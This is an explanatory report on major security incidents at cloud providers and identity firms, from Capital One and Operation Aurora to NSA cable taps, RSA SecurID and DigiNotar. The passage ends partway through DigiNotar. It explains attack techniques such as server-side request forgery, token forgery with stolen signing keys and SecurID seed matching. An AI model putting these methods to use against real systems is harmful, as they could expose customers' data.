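# Security failures at the largest cloud providers, and what they show about trusting others with valuable assets

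## What a customer entrusts to a cloud provider

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet. A customer keeps its mail and databases in a provider's data centres instead of on machines in its own building, and pays for what it uses. The few companies that do this at global scale are called hyperscalers. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. In the second quarter of 2026 they held 28, 20 and 15 percent of a market worth $143 billion that quarter, according to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Oracle is among the smaller providers behind them.

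The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists personal records, diplomats' mail and trade secrets among the things customers keep in cloud providers' data centres. The Board, a panel that studied major cyber incidents for the government, calls the providers "custodians" of these assets. A custodian holds an asset for its owner and can expose it through its own failure, as a bank can with a safe deposit box. More recently, customers have also entrusted providers with the weights of advanced AI models, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy.

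### Many tenants on one machine

A hyperscaler's customer is a tenant, with a separate account or organisation inside a system it shares with strangers. Sharing makes the cloud cheap, because one tenant can use a machine that another leaves idle, but it also creates the basic risk. Microsoft's *Azure isolation*, a technical guide for customers, warns that another tenant on the same server may be "an arbitrary and potentially malicious user".

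AWS's Lambda service runs short pieces of customers' code on demand. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), one server can run thousands of Lambda's small virtual machines at once, and the service had hundreds of thousands of customers. AWS (2026) reported that by June 2026 the same technology carried more than 15 trillion Lambda runs a month.

An attacker may even be able to choose its neighbours. In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) opened several accounts at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, started machines in different patterns, and tested which ones had landed on the same physical computer. After at least 190 runs per provider, they found patterns that put an attacker beside a chosen victim up to ten times as often as random placement would. That was over a decade ago, and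 Microsoft now describes its placement method as "nearly impossible to predict". A prudent tenant should still assume that a hostile neighbour is possible and ask how the provider keeps their machines separate.

The main barrier between customers is the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into separate virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and behaves as if it had the hardware to itself. On Azure, all customer code runs in virtual machines, and the hypervisor passes every hardware request to the host computer, so customers never access the hardware directly.

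Containers are a lighter alternative to virtual machines. They package programs separately but share the core of a single operating system, with rules about which of its functions each program may call. They start quickly and add little overhead, but a bug in the shared core can expose everyone on the machine. When AWS built Lambda, it judged containers too weak to separate customers and used virtual machines instead. It later wrote Firecracker, a smaller program for setting up virtual machines. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in a widely used alternative, so it has fewer places for a mistake that an attacker could use.

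Network rules limit which machines can communicate. Azure blocks all traffic to and from a new virtual machine and then adds exceptions. Filters on the host stop a machine from forging its address or receiving messages meant for another. Further rules keep customers' machines from opening a connection to the control plane, the provider's systems that create, configure and grant access to customers' resources. A tenant that could command the control plane could give itself access to other customers' resources without breaking the isolation between their machines.

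How much customers share depends on the service. In a managed service, the provider runs software such as a database on the customer's behalf, and customers may share much more than hardware. In Microsoft's cloud SQL database, for example, a "server" is a collection of databases managed together, not a physical or virtual machine. A customer can also pay for a physical server of its own, but on Azure even that server uses the same network and storage systems as everyone else's, and the same identity system controls access to it.

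### Tokens and signing keys

The identity system can make all the other barriers irrelevant. Suppose an employee of a shipping company opens her work mail in a browser. The mail service cannot yet identify her, so it sends the browser to the provider's identity system, where she types her password and approves a prompt on her phone. The identity system then creates a token, a digital pass that records who she is, which tenant she belongs to, which service the pass is for and when it expires. It signs the token with a signing key, a secret that only the identity system should hold. The browser returns the token to the mail service, which checks the signature against a matching public key and opens her mailbox.

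The mail service never receives the password. It relies entirely on the signature, so anyone with a copy of the signing key can create a token in the name of the employee, or her chief executive, and log in without a password or a phone prompt. The Cyber Safety Review Board compares signing keys to crown jewels, but unlike jewels, a key can be stolen by copying it and leaving the original in place.

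Forged tokens are also hard to spot because a token signed with a stolen key looks legitimate, as Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, explains in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*. Providers often log too little activity and delete the logs too soon for anyone to find the forgeries afterwards, according to Clayton Romans in *Securing Core Cloud Identity Infrastructure*, a post for the US cyber agency CISA.

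The harm a stolen key can do depends on its scope, meaning which customers and services it works for and how long it stays valid. A key that signs for one tenant and expires in a month can do limited harm. In 2023, attackers read US officials' mail using a stolen Microsoft key that worked for millions of accounts and stayed valid for years. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft written after several such incidents, recommends that providers limit what each key can sign for and how long it stays valid.

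### Three questions about a custodian

An owner deciding whether to trust a custodian needs to know whether it can keep attackers out, whether it will notice when it fails, and whether it will disclose the failure promptly and accurately.

A provider can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A company with strong defences but poor records might rarely lose anything, yet not know when it does. Another might detect a theft within hours but delay telling the owner. Detection matters more for data than for physical valuables, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An owner who learns of a theft quickly can still change passwords, warn the people affected or move what remains, but a year later it is mostly too late to do so. The Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 criticisms of Microsoft covered all three questions: avoidable errors let the attackers in, a customer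 noticed before Microsoft did, and Microsoft left an inaccurate public statement uncorrected for months.

Disclosure also matters to anyone judging providers from outside, because much of what the public knows about their failures comes from the providers themselves. The Board noted that providers do not always publish flaws in their cloud systems when customers do not need to act to fix them. A short list of known failures could therefore reflect either good defences or incomplete disclosure.

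### Four classes of incident

News reports tend to lump together everything that goes wrong "in the cloud". For judging a custodian it helps to sort incidents by what failed:

- Corporate intrusions, in which attackers enter the network where the provider's own staff read mail, write code and run systems.
- Key theft, in which attackers take signing keys or other identity data and can then pass as legitimate users.
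- Cross-tenant flaws, meaning defects in the provider's system that let one tenant reach another's data or powers. An escape, where someone breaks out of a virtual machine or container into the computer that hosts it, is the classic example.
- Customer-side attacks, which exploit a customer's own mistakes or stolen accounts while the provider's systems work as designed.

These categories overlap somewhat, since attackers may enter a corporate network to steal a key. The most important distinction is between customer-side attacks and the rest, and it follows the industry's usual division of responsibilities. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, the provider secures the underlying infrastructure and issues and signs tokens, while the customer sets its own access rules, protects its own credentials and enforces strong logins. A customer can prevent a customer-side attack by doing its part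 well, but that won't protect it if the provider loses a signing key.

### Capital One, 2019

The best-known cloud breach was mostly an attack on the provider's customers. Paige Thompson had worked as an engineer on Amazon's S3 storage service. More than two years after leaving, she ran a script that scanned millions of public AWS addresses for customers with weak settings, according to *USA v. Thompson* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on an appeal of her sentence. She obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30, including personal information on 98 million Americans from Capital One, a large US bank.

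The court's account does not describe Thompson using access or secrets from her former job at Amazon, though that job made headlines. She got in through a firewall that the bank ran itself. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains that Capital One had misconfigured the open-source firewall so that an outsider could make it relay requests to other systems, a technique known as server-side request forgery. Thompson had it relay a request to AWS's metadata service, which supplies a cloud server with temporary credentials for the resources it needs. The firewall passed the credentials back to her, which let her download the bank's files with an ordinary copying command.

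Nobody at the bank caught this. In June 2019 Thompson sent messages about the theft to a security professional, who told Capital One.

Regulators blamed Capital One, the cloud customer. The OCC (2020), which supervises US national banks, fined it $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. The bank paid another $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*). AWS also blamed the bank. Its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that the firewall error caused the breach and that permissions "likely broader than intended" made it worse.

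Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden disagreed, arguing that Amazon ["shares some responsibility"]. In a letter described in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, they pointed out that Google had built in mandatory protection against this kind of relayed request in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, while Amazon had not, although researchers had discussed the danger publicly for five years. AWS called the letter baseless and said that an intruder with that much access could have used other methods.

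The theft could not have happened without the bank's errors, and AWS is probably right that such broad permissions were risky whatever the method of attack. But the senators' comparison is fair because it compares AWS with its direct competitors on a safeguard that only the provider could build into the service. AWS also may not have detected all such thefts. Schmidt told Wyden in August 2019 that AWS knew of no other "noteworthy" compromises of its customers by this technique, though he said there might have been small ones that nobody had reported to it. Thompson had by then taken data from some 30 organisations. According to CIO Dive, AWS said it would start scanning public addresses for problems with customers' firewalls, which is roughly how Thompson had found her targets.

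### Storm-2949, 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft described a campaign by a group it tracks as Storm-2949, in which the provider's share of the blame looks smaller still. The attackers started a password reset for an employee's account at the target organisation and persuaded the employee to approve the security prompts, probably by posing as the IT help desk. They then changed the password, removed the employee's phone from the account and registered their own. They repeated this with several people, choosing IT staff and senior leaders.

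Some of these accounts had wide administrative powers over the organisation's Azure systems, and the attackers used them much as an administrator would. They downloaded thousands of files from cloud folders in one action. They changed the settings of a key vault, a store for passwords and other secrets, and read dozens of secrets within four minutes. Those secrets gave them access to the organisation's main application and a database. They altered the database's firewall rules to reach it, then deleted the altered rules. They also copied data from storage for days.

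In Microsoft's account, the attackers could do only what the victim's own accounts could do. They tried to add their own credentials to an application's identity, but the stolen account lacked the permission. They ran a script on a virtual machine to fetch secrets from the vault, and it failed for the same reason. Microsoft describes no flaw in Azure and no access to any other tenant. Its account calls for some caution, because it describes an attack on Microsoft's own customer and also promotes Microsoft's security products. The password reset process may also have been too easy to abuse, but the same con would work on the staff of a company that used another cloud or none.

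### What remains once customers' mistakes are set aside

Counting customer-side attacks would mainly measure how many customers a provider has and how careless they are, so AWS, which has the largest share of the market, would tend to look worst. These attacks do show how well a provider's default settings protect customers from their own errors, as the dispute over Capital One illustrates. That protection matters a lot to a small firm but less to the owner of something extremely valuable, who can afford to hire people to check the firewall, restrict permissions and require logins that an attacker cannot get past with a phone call.

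Even a careful customer cannot repair the hypervisor, guard the provider's signing keys or keep spies out of the provider's corporate email. The customer has to rely on the provider for these things. This report therefore examines corporate intrusions, key thefts and cross-tenant flaws for what they show about entrusting an extremely valuable asset to a hyperscaler.

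## 2009 to 2013: state intrusions into Google and the redesign that followed

In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its corporate network. The attack, now called Operation Aurora, reached the software that logs people in to Google's services. In 2013 leaked documents showed that American and British intelligence agencies had been copying data as it moved between Google's data centres. Both operations exploited Google's trust in its internal network. Google has spent much of the time since then trying to remove that trust from its systems.

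### Operation Aurora

The attack began with an instant message to a Google employee in China, according to *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (Markoff, 2010), a New York Times report that relied on an anonymous source with direct knowledge of the investigation. The employee clicked a link to a website the attackers had prepared, which gave them access to the employee's computer.

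*Security Advisory 979352 Released* (Microsoft, 2010) confirmed that a flaw in the browser Internet Explorer was one of the ways into Google. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine. Microsoft had seen attacks only on Internet Explorer 6, which was more than eight years old, and newer versions had protections that limited the damage. But even a careful user had no fix to install in December 2009. Microsoft first warned customers on January 14, 2010, and had released an update by January 21, according to its revised advisory (2010).

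The intruders moved on to the computers of a group of software developers at Google's headquarters in California, then took control of the repository where the group kept its source code, the instructions from which engineers build programs. They seem to have known whom to look for, as they had the names of the developers of Gaia, Google's login system, and could read an internal directory that described each employee's work. They copied Gaia's source code to computers at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company, and Markoff's source did not know where it went next. The raid on Gaia took less than two days.

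Gaia let people sign in once and then use almost all of Google's web services. The intruders do not appear to have taken any Gmail passwords. Source code alone does not let anyone forge a login, but it does show how the system checks logins and where it might be weak. Records of unfixed bugs, which George Kurtz of the security firm McAfee called "the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow", may also be in a repository.

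An intruder who controls a repository may also be able to change its code. *Operation Aurora*, an account by the cloud software industry body CNCF, lists more than 34 affected organisations and raises the possibility of stealthy changes to their products. Experts told Markoff that the attackers might have wanted to plant a back door in Gaia, which Google would then have installed in its data centres worldwide. The experts thought this would have been remarkably difficult, especially once Google knew of the theft. Nobody has reported finding such a back door.

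The attackers were also interested in keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board records that the group tried to learn where login source code was kept, which engineers worked on it, how organisations deployed their login systems, and where and how those organisations managed the keys for login cookies. A browser stores a login cookie after a successful login and presents it on later visits, so that the user does not have to type the password again. As with tokens, anyone who steals the key can forge these cookies.

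The Board learned this from a Google briefing, so it is the victim's interpretation of what the attackers wanted. The theft of Gaia's code fits that interpretation well. Google also linked the Aurora group to the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA and to the group that used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023. If Google is right, the same people, or people close to them, were seeking the keys to login systems for well over a decade.

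### What Google disclosed

Google detected the attack in mid-December 2009 and announced it on January 12, 2010, in *A new approach to China*. The company said that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had targeted at least twenty other large companies, which it was notifying. It also said that it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine, even if that meant closing it.

According to the statement, a primary goal of the attack was to reach the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google believed that the attackers had entered only two accounts and had seen subject lines and details such as the account's creation date, but not the content of emails. It had separately found that outsiders were routinely reading the accounts of dozens of other advocates for human rights in China. It blamed those cases on phishing or malicious software on the users' computers,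 which would make them customer-side attacks. In early January, officials at Stanford told Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old student and Tibetan activist, to contact Google because someone had hacked her Gmail account, according to a New York Times article that Citizen Lab reproduced.

Google's disclosure was unusually open for the time. Its executives said privately that they had been far more transparent than the other victims, the vast majority of which had not acknowledged being attacked. But Google left out a good deal. The public learned only in April, from Markoff's anonymous source, that the "intellectual property" included the login system. Google declined to comment on the new details.

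The other omission took more than three years to come out. In May 2013, *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013), a Washington Post report citing current and former US officials, revealed that the intruders had also reached a database of surveillance orders. It held years of information on thousands of orders that let law enforcement agencies monitor suspects' email, including some from the secret court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign spies. A foreign intelligence service that could read those orders might learn which of its agents the FBI had identified, then pull them out or use them to feed the FBI false information.

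Google told the FBI about the database soon after discovering the breach but did not tell the public. Some of the orders were classified, so it may have had little choice. Google argued with the FBI and the Justice Department for months over access to its technical logs, and turned away an FBI agent who came to its headquarters without guarantees about the scope of the investigation. The FBI eventually found no damage to national security.

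It is less clear whether attackers also looked for accounts under wiretap orders at Microsoft. In April 2013 David Aucsmith, a senior Microsoft official, said at a conference that they had. Microsoft then disputed that the Aurora campaign had compromised its servers, and Aucsmith said he had not been citing any specific findings by the company.

It is also unclear how long the intruders were inside Google. Nakashima's sources said at least a year, while Markoff reported a raid of under two days. Both could be true if the two days covered only the theft of Gaia. In that case, Google noticed the final theft quickly, but only after missing the intruders for a long time.

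### MUSCULAR

The next known intrusion into Google was by the US and British governments. In October 2013 the Washington Post used documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report on MUSCULAR, a programme run by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The report, reprinted in The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), describes a tap on the fibre-optic cables between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's.

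Both companies kept copies of users' data in several places to guard against loss and speed up their services, so large amounts of it were always moving between sites. Yahoo sometimes sent a user's entire email archive. At undisclosed points outside the United States, the agencies copied everything on the cables into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA tools then decoded the companies' internal data formats, and filters discarded unwanted material, such as web pages that Google's search engine had collected. Other filters picked out what the agency wanted. The British let the NSA supply 100,000 search terms.

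According to an internal NSA accounting dated January 9, 2013, the programme had sent 181,280,466 new records to the agency's headquarters in the previous 30 days, or about six million a day. The records ranged from data on who had emailed whom to content such as text, audio and video. The total counts records from both companies, so it does not show how many people were affected or how much of the material came from Google.

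The tap worked because the traffic on these cables was unencrypted. After Aurora, Google had added a layer of encryption to Gmail, but it protected messages only between the user's computer and Google. A hand-drawn sketch on an NSA slide shows the point where the public internet meets Google's internal network, with a smiley face and a note that encryption is "added and removed here!" Beyond that point, the data travelled on lines that Google had bought or leased for its own use, and insiders said the companies had reason to think those lines were safe.

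Google said it was "not aware of this activity". That is easy to believe, since someone can copy the signal from a cable without touching the computers at either end. Google's ability to notice intruders, which was fairly good in December 2009, was therefore no use here, and Google's customers learned of the tap from a leak.

Google had suspected this kind of intrusion. Press Herald (2013) reported in September that the company had approved a plan in 2012 to encrypt the links and sped up the work in June 2013, after the first Snowden stories. After the October report, Google's chief legal officer said the company had been extending encryption, "especially the links in the slide", according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA* reported that Mike Hearn, a Google security engineer, announced in November that all the traffic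 shown in the NSA's slides was now encrypted.

Encryption makes a copied stream useless to anyone without the keys, but it does not stop a government from hacking a particular user's computer or obtaining data through a court order. The NSA already had a legal route to Google's data through the PRISM programme, which required US companies to hand over material that matched court-approved search terms. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said the NSA would still get into any system it really wanted to, and that the purpose of encryption was to make "dragnet surveillance impossible".

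### BeyondCorp

In a conventional company network, a firewall separates the outside world from an internal network where staff can use the company's applications. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014), Google's first paper on its new design, points out that an attacker who gets past the firewall has fairly easy access to everything behind it. The Aurora intruders went from one employee's computer in China to developers' computers in California. The explainer *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* traces the BeyondCorp design directly to that attack.

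BeyondCorp removes the privileged internal network. Google put its internal applications on the public internet, behind a system that checks every request. *BeyondCorp: Design to Deployment at Google*, by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, describes a policy of treating the office network as no more trustworthy than any other. When an employee opens an application, the system assigns a tier of access based on who she is, which device she is using and what state the device is in. Each application requires a certain tier. An engineer on a well-maintained company laptop can therefore work from a café as easily as from her desk, while someone who plugs in an unknown computer at headquarters gets no access. Google says most of its employees use the system every day.

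BeyondCorp would probably have made the Aurora attack harder. It might have given a computer with an outdated browser a low trust tier, and a foothold in the China office would not have brought the attackers any closer to the developers' machines. But once the attackers controlled a logged-in Gaia developer's laptop, they would have looked like that developer on an approved device.

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper by two members of Google's security staff, illustrates a limit of BeyondCorp with an AI agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports. A salesperson for one region prompts it to fetch a highly sensitive strategy document. Under BeyondCorp the request succeeds, because the salesperson and the agent both have valid identities and certificates and are both allowed to use the application. BeyondCorp doesn't check whether the salesperson has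 any reason to read that particular file.

Beyond Zero, the planned successor, is meant to decide whether to authorise each action. It combines fixed rules with an AI system that uses information about what each employee is working on and how sensitive each file is. It can allow a request, refuse it, or require more proof, such as a touch on a security key or a manager's approval. A slower analysis looks for patterns, such as a person opening 500 percent more files than colleagues in similar jobs. In a LinkedIn post quoted by InfoQ (2026), Valente wrote that authorising every action "seemed like overkill at first", before Google had hundreds of thousands of workers and millions of agents.

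### Security keys

By early 2017 Google required its staff to log in with a physical security key as well as a password. CircleID's *Google Credits USB-Based Security Keys for Successfully Protecting Its 85000 Employees* (2018) describes the key as a small device that the employee plugs into the computer and activates by pressing a button. The key protects against phishing because its response is tied to the address of the website the browser is visiting. If an employee types her password into a fake login page, the attackers get the password, but the key's response to the fake address does not work on the real site. A code sent to a phone lacks this protection because the victim can be tricked into passing it on.

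In July 2018 Krebs on Security reported that nobody had successfully phished any of Google's more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since early 2017. Google's own statement, quoted in Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018), was slightly narrower. It said there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since it introduced the keys, which leaves open the possibility of unnoticed takeovers. Google also gave no figure for the years before, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, luck is an unlikely explanation for zero known cases among 85,000 such attractive targets, and there is a clear technical reason to expect the keys to work.

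They would not have stopped Aurora, however. Those attackers used a browser flaw to take over a computer, and an intruder who controls a computer can wait for its owner to log in.

### Controls inside the data centres

Google's papers on its infrastructure describe similar checks on the programs and machines that handle customers' data. When one internal service calls another, for instance when Gmail asks for a user's contacts, each proves its identity with a certificate, and the two encrypt their traffic. The receiving service also checks whether the caller may make the request. A spy on the cable sees only encrypted data, and an intruder who takes over one service cannot simply get data from all others. Google dates its work on this system to 2007, so the redesign was not purely a reaction to Aurora. The system evidently did not protect all traffic between data centres by 2013.

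These checks rely on each machine running the software it should. Google therefore fits servers with Titan, a security chip it designed. When a server starts, Titan checks the signature on the machine's most basic software before the main processor may run it. The chip also holds a unique secret that the machine uses to prove its identity. Engineers call this kind of chip a hardware root of trust, because all the later checks depend on it and an attacker cannot easily change it by tampering with software.

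Google also limits what a single employee can do. Before a program starts in its data centres, a system called Binary Authorization for Borg can check that the code came from the official repository, that a second engineer reviewed it and that Google's own build system produced it. Where Google fully enforces these rules, a rogue developer or an intruder on a developer's laptop cannot single-handedly put altered code into a live service. This addresses the fear of a back door in Gaia, but it does not prevent the kind of theft that happened, because anyone allowed to read the code can still copy it.

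### Did the redesign work?

In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), two Google security executives, write of BeyondCorp's "success" inside the company and say it has made users safer, but they give no figures for intrusions stopped or caught. The same post introduces a replacement, and Valente and Zalewski call BeyondCorp's assumptions "no longer sufficient". This doesn't necessarily mean BeyondCorp failed, since its designers had human employees in mind and AI agents now make requests far faster than people do. But one of the paper's examples is an outsider who buys a contractor's stolen login, which was already an ordinary threat in 2014.

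Much of the evidence for Google's redesign comes from Google itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board compared the large providers and found that Google and others had redesigned their login systems after Aurora in ways that Microsoft had not. Google's changes included keeping a record of the login tokens it issues and replacing keys automatically. The Board was independent and had no obvious reason to flatter Google, but its footnotes show that its description of these changes came from a meeting with Google. Misleading a federal review would be risky, so the description is decent evidence that the controls exist, but it does not test how well they work. The evidence that Google encrypted the links between its data centres also comes from statements by the company and its staff.

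The remaining evidence is that nobody has reported another theft of Google's login code, or of a key that opens its customers' accounts, in the nearly seventeen years since Aurora. Google remained an obvious target, and the group that Google linked to Aurora apparently kept looking for login keys elsewhere and was using one of Microsoft's in 2023. If Google's defences had stayed as they were in 2009, such a long run without a known repeat would be rather surprising.

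The lack of a publicly known repeat would be stronger evidence if Google's failures reliably became public, but the events of 2009 to 2013 suggest that they don't. Google announced the Aurora intrusion itself, but an anonymous source revealed the theft of the login code, officials revealed the breach of the surveillance database three years later, and Snowden revealed MUSCULAR. These failures all came out eventually, but that doesn't show that a repeat would have too, because we can't count any failures that stayed secret. Google could not have disclosed the MUSCULAR tap because it did not know about it.

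We also can't tell from the record which change made the difference. Over the same years, browsers began to update themselves, Google spent far more on security, and attackers may have found easier targets. The cause matters less to a customer than the result. My guess is that Google is much harder to steal from than it was in 2009. I base this mainly on the new controls, which block specific steps that the attackers took, and less on the fact that no second attack like Aurora has come to light.

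## 2011: RSA SecurID and DigiNotar

The intruders at Google had copied the code of a login system, and in 2011 attackers went after two companies whose business was proving identity for others. RSA, an American security firm, made the fobs that tens of millions of people used to log in at work. DigiNotar, a small Dutch firm, was a certificate authority, a company that issues the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. Thousands of organisations depended on secrets that each company held, much as cloud customers depend on a provider's signing keys, though neither company ran a cloud. RSA recovered from its breach, but DigiNotar went bankrupt about three weeks after its breach became public.

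### How a SecurID fob works

A SecurID fob is a keyring-sized device that displays a six-digit code, which typically changes every 60 seconds. (RSA called the fobs tokens, but they are unrelated to the signed tokens used in cloud logins.) Each fob contains a clock and a seed, a secret number unique to that fob. It uses a fixed formula to calculate the code from the seed and the current time. The customer's login server holds a copy of the seed, does the same calculation, and admits the employee if the code she enters matches. A thief who had only her password would have to guess the code, out of a million possibilities, before it changed.

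Many of RSA's partners knew the formula, according to a technical analysis from Sophos, so the system's security depended on keeping the seeds secret. RSA generated them and sent each customer its own set on a CD. It also kept a copy on a server called the seed warehouse, in case a customer's CD or server failed, as Andy Greenberg explains in WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* (2021). A thief who reached the warehouse could therefore copy the seeds for every customer, rather than just the set held by one bank, and more than 40 million fobs were in use.

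To open an account, a thief who has the seeds also needs a user name, a password or PIN, and a way to tell which of the 40 million seeds is in that user's fob. The thief can identify the seed by capturing codes with a fake login page. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so only about 40 of the seeds will match the first code. A second code from the same fob almost certainly leaves a single seed.

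### From a spreadsheet to the seeds

In early March 2011 an RSA employee in Australia opened an email with the subject "2011 Recruitment plan". According to an analysis by the security firm F-Secure, relayed in Schneier's *Details of the RSA Hack*, the one-line message asked him to look at the attached spreadsheet, which was blank except for an X. Code hidden in the spreadsheet exploited an unfixed flaw in Adobe Flash and gave the attackers control of his computer. F-Secure's Timo Hirvonen said that a more recent version of Windows or Office would have stopped the attack.

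The attackers then pulled passwords out of the computer's memory, used them to log in to other machines, and repeated this until they had administrators' accounts. RSA executives told WIRED that an air gap protected the manufacturing network, meaning that no computer on it was connected to the internet, but Todd Leetham, one of the analysts who hunted the intruders, said that one server on RSA's ordinary network could reach the seed warehouse through a firewall. It did so every 15 minutes to fetch seeds for new CDs. The attackers took over this server and sent thousands of requests a second through it. They spent nine hours copying seeds to a hacked machine at Rackspace, a hosting company that the Aurora intruders had also used. Leetham found the thieves' password for that machine in the logs and logged in to delete the stolen file, but they had removed it seconds earlier.

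RSA did unusually well to notice the intrusion itself. *Written Testimony*, given to Congress by RSA's executive chairman (Coviello, 2011), cites a Verizon study in which victims learned of 86 percent of breaches from outsiders. On March 8 an RSA systems administrator saw that someone had logged in from a computer they did not normally use, and insisted on an investigation although a senior engineer thought it was nothing. Within days the security team was shutting the intruders out of systems minutes after they entered. Even so, the thieves managed to copy the seeds within nine hours, and RSA could not get them back.

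Coviello also said in October 2011 that two groups working for one state had carried out the attack, according to International Business Times' *SecurID maker says single nation behind data breach*. WIRED points to a unit of the Chinese army, while Google blames the group behind Aurora, and both could be right if two groups were involved.

### What RSA withheld

RSA's executives met on March 16 to decide what to do. Sam Curry, then a senior executive at RSA, recalled on Malicious Life, a podcast from the security firm Cybereason, that one of them said, "We don't have to say anything", because no law or contract required RSA to disclose the theft. Coviello rejected the idea, and RSA went public 21 hours after it was sure of the theft. Staff then phoned each customer and advised them to add or lengthen PINs.

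That was fast, but RSA did not tell customers what they most needed to know, which was whether the thieves had taken their seed records. In its open letter, RSA admitted the loss of "certain information" about SecurID. It was confident that the theft did not allow a "successful direct attack" on customers, but said the information might be used to weaken their logins in a broader attack. Carr (2011), in *Breach of Trust*, pointed out that RSA's own list of frequently asked questions asked about the seed records, and that RSA answered that an attacker would also need information only the customer held. Carr concluded that the attackers "took everything", which goes further than the evidence, but RSA had certainly avoided the question.

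RSA told more to customers who signed nondisclosure agreements, IT World Canada reported in *RSA divulges details of hack on its SecurID system*. Ron Gula, who ran a security company that used SecurID, balked at signing and asked, "Why hide it?" RSA had a fair reason to hide some of it. Some RSA staff believed that the warehouse had stored the seeds encrypted. If so, the thieves still needed a decryption key, and RSA would have told them what to steal next by saying so publicly. But a defence contractor could not decide whether to stop using its fobs without knowing whether a foreign government had its seeds. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University made a similar complaint in *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), after reports that someone had attacked Lockheed Martin.

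### The attack on Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin, a large US weapons maker, detected the attack in May 2011. According to SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011), RSA confirmed in June that the attackers had used information stolen from RSA, and offered new fobs to customers with "concentrated user bases", typically those protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. Lockheed said it had lost nothing sensitive. Alexander (2012), then director of the NSA, told the Senate that the RSA theft had led to attackers using "counterfeit credentials" against at least one defence contractor.

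Ten years later, when their nondisclosure agreements had expired, several former RSA executives gave a different account. Coviello told WIRED that he did not think the Lockheed attack had anything to do with RSA. In the second part of Malicious Life's *RSA Breach*, Curry said that the attackers had returned about five weeks after the first theft and failed to get in. In October 2011, he said, RSA found evidence that they had probably come back for the decryption key, so they could not have had it before and the stolen seeds were useless. RSA kept this to itself because it was "not worth a third news media hype wave".

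Lockheed's evidence is stronger. A source there told WIRED that the company watched intruders enter working SecurID codes for employees who still had their fobs. After Lockheed replaced those fobs, the intruders kept trying codes from the old ones. Someone who had only tricked an employee into revealing a code could not have generated new ones for a retired fob, so the intruders must have had the seeds. They might have stolen the seeds from Lockheed's own login server, but Lockheed's investigators blamed the supplier. Curry's argument depends on a guess about why the attackers came back, and his recollections are not always reliable. He presented the involvement of two groups as a revelation on the podcast, though Coviello had announced it in 2011. He also said the thieves got half the data, while Leetham believed they got all of it.

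RSA served its customers badly, whichever account is right. If the executives are right, RSA let thousands of customers believe for a decade that the theft had done harm when it hadn't. If Lockheed is right, RSA reached a false and comforting conclusion about its own failure, and nobody outside the company could correct it because RSA never published it.

### How a certificate authority vouches for a website

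Encryption hides what passes between a browser and a website, but it does not prove that the website is genuine. To prove this, the site presents a certificate, a small file that ties its name to its public key. A certificate authority is supposed to check that the applicant controls the name, then sign the certificate with its signing key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and accept certificates signed by any of them.

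In 2011, almost any certificate authority on browsers' trusted lists could vouch for any website. DigiNotar had begun as a venture of Dutch notaries and worked mostly for Dutch institutions, but nearly every browser would accept a certificate it signed for google.com, even if Google had not requested it. Google's users therefore depended on the security of a company most of them had never heard of.

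### The DigiNotar intrusion

Staff at DigiNotar needed a card, a hand scan and a PIN to get through the series of locked doors to the room that held its certificate servers. The company stored its signing keys in a hardware module designed to prevent copying, and an employee had to insert a smartcard to activate each key.

The network was much weaker. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), describes a network divided into 24 segments, with a firewall that allowed many exceptions between them. All the certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one user name and password gave access to all of them, and the password was easy to guess by brute force. In the first week of the investigation, Fox-IT found that the public web servers ran outdated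 software and that none of the servers it examined had antivirus protection, according to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011).

The intruder entered through the public web servers on June 17, 2011, moved into the office network, and reached the segment with the certificate servers on July 1. The first forged certificate followed on July 10. While a key was active, the hardware module signed whatever the certificate servers sent it, so the intruder could forge certificates without stealing a key. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had activated most of the keys, but some of the servers were signing routine lists automatically, which suggests that their keys were active during the intrusion. A hardware module can stop an intruder from copying a key, but it gives much less protection if the intruder controls a computer that is allowed to use the key.

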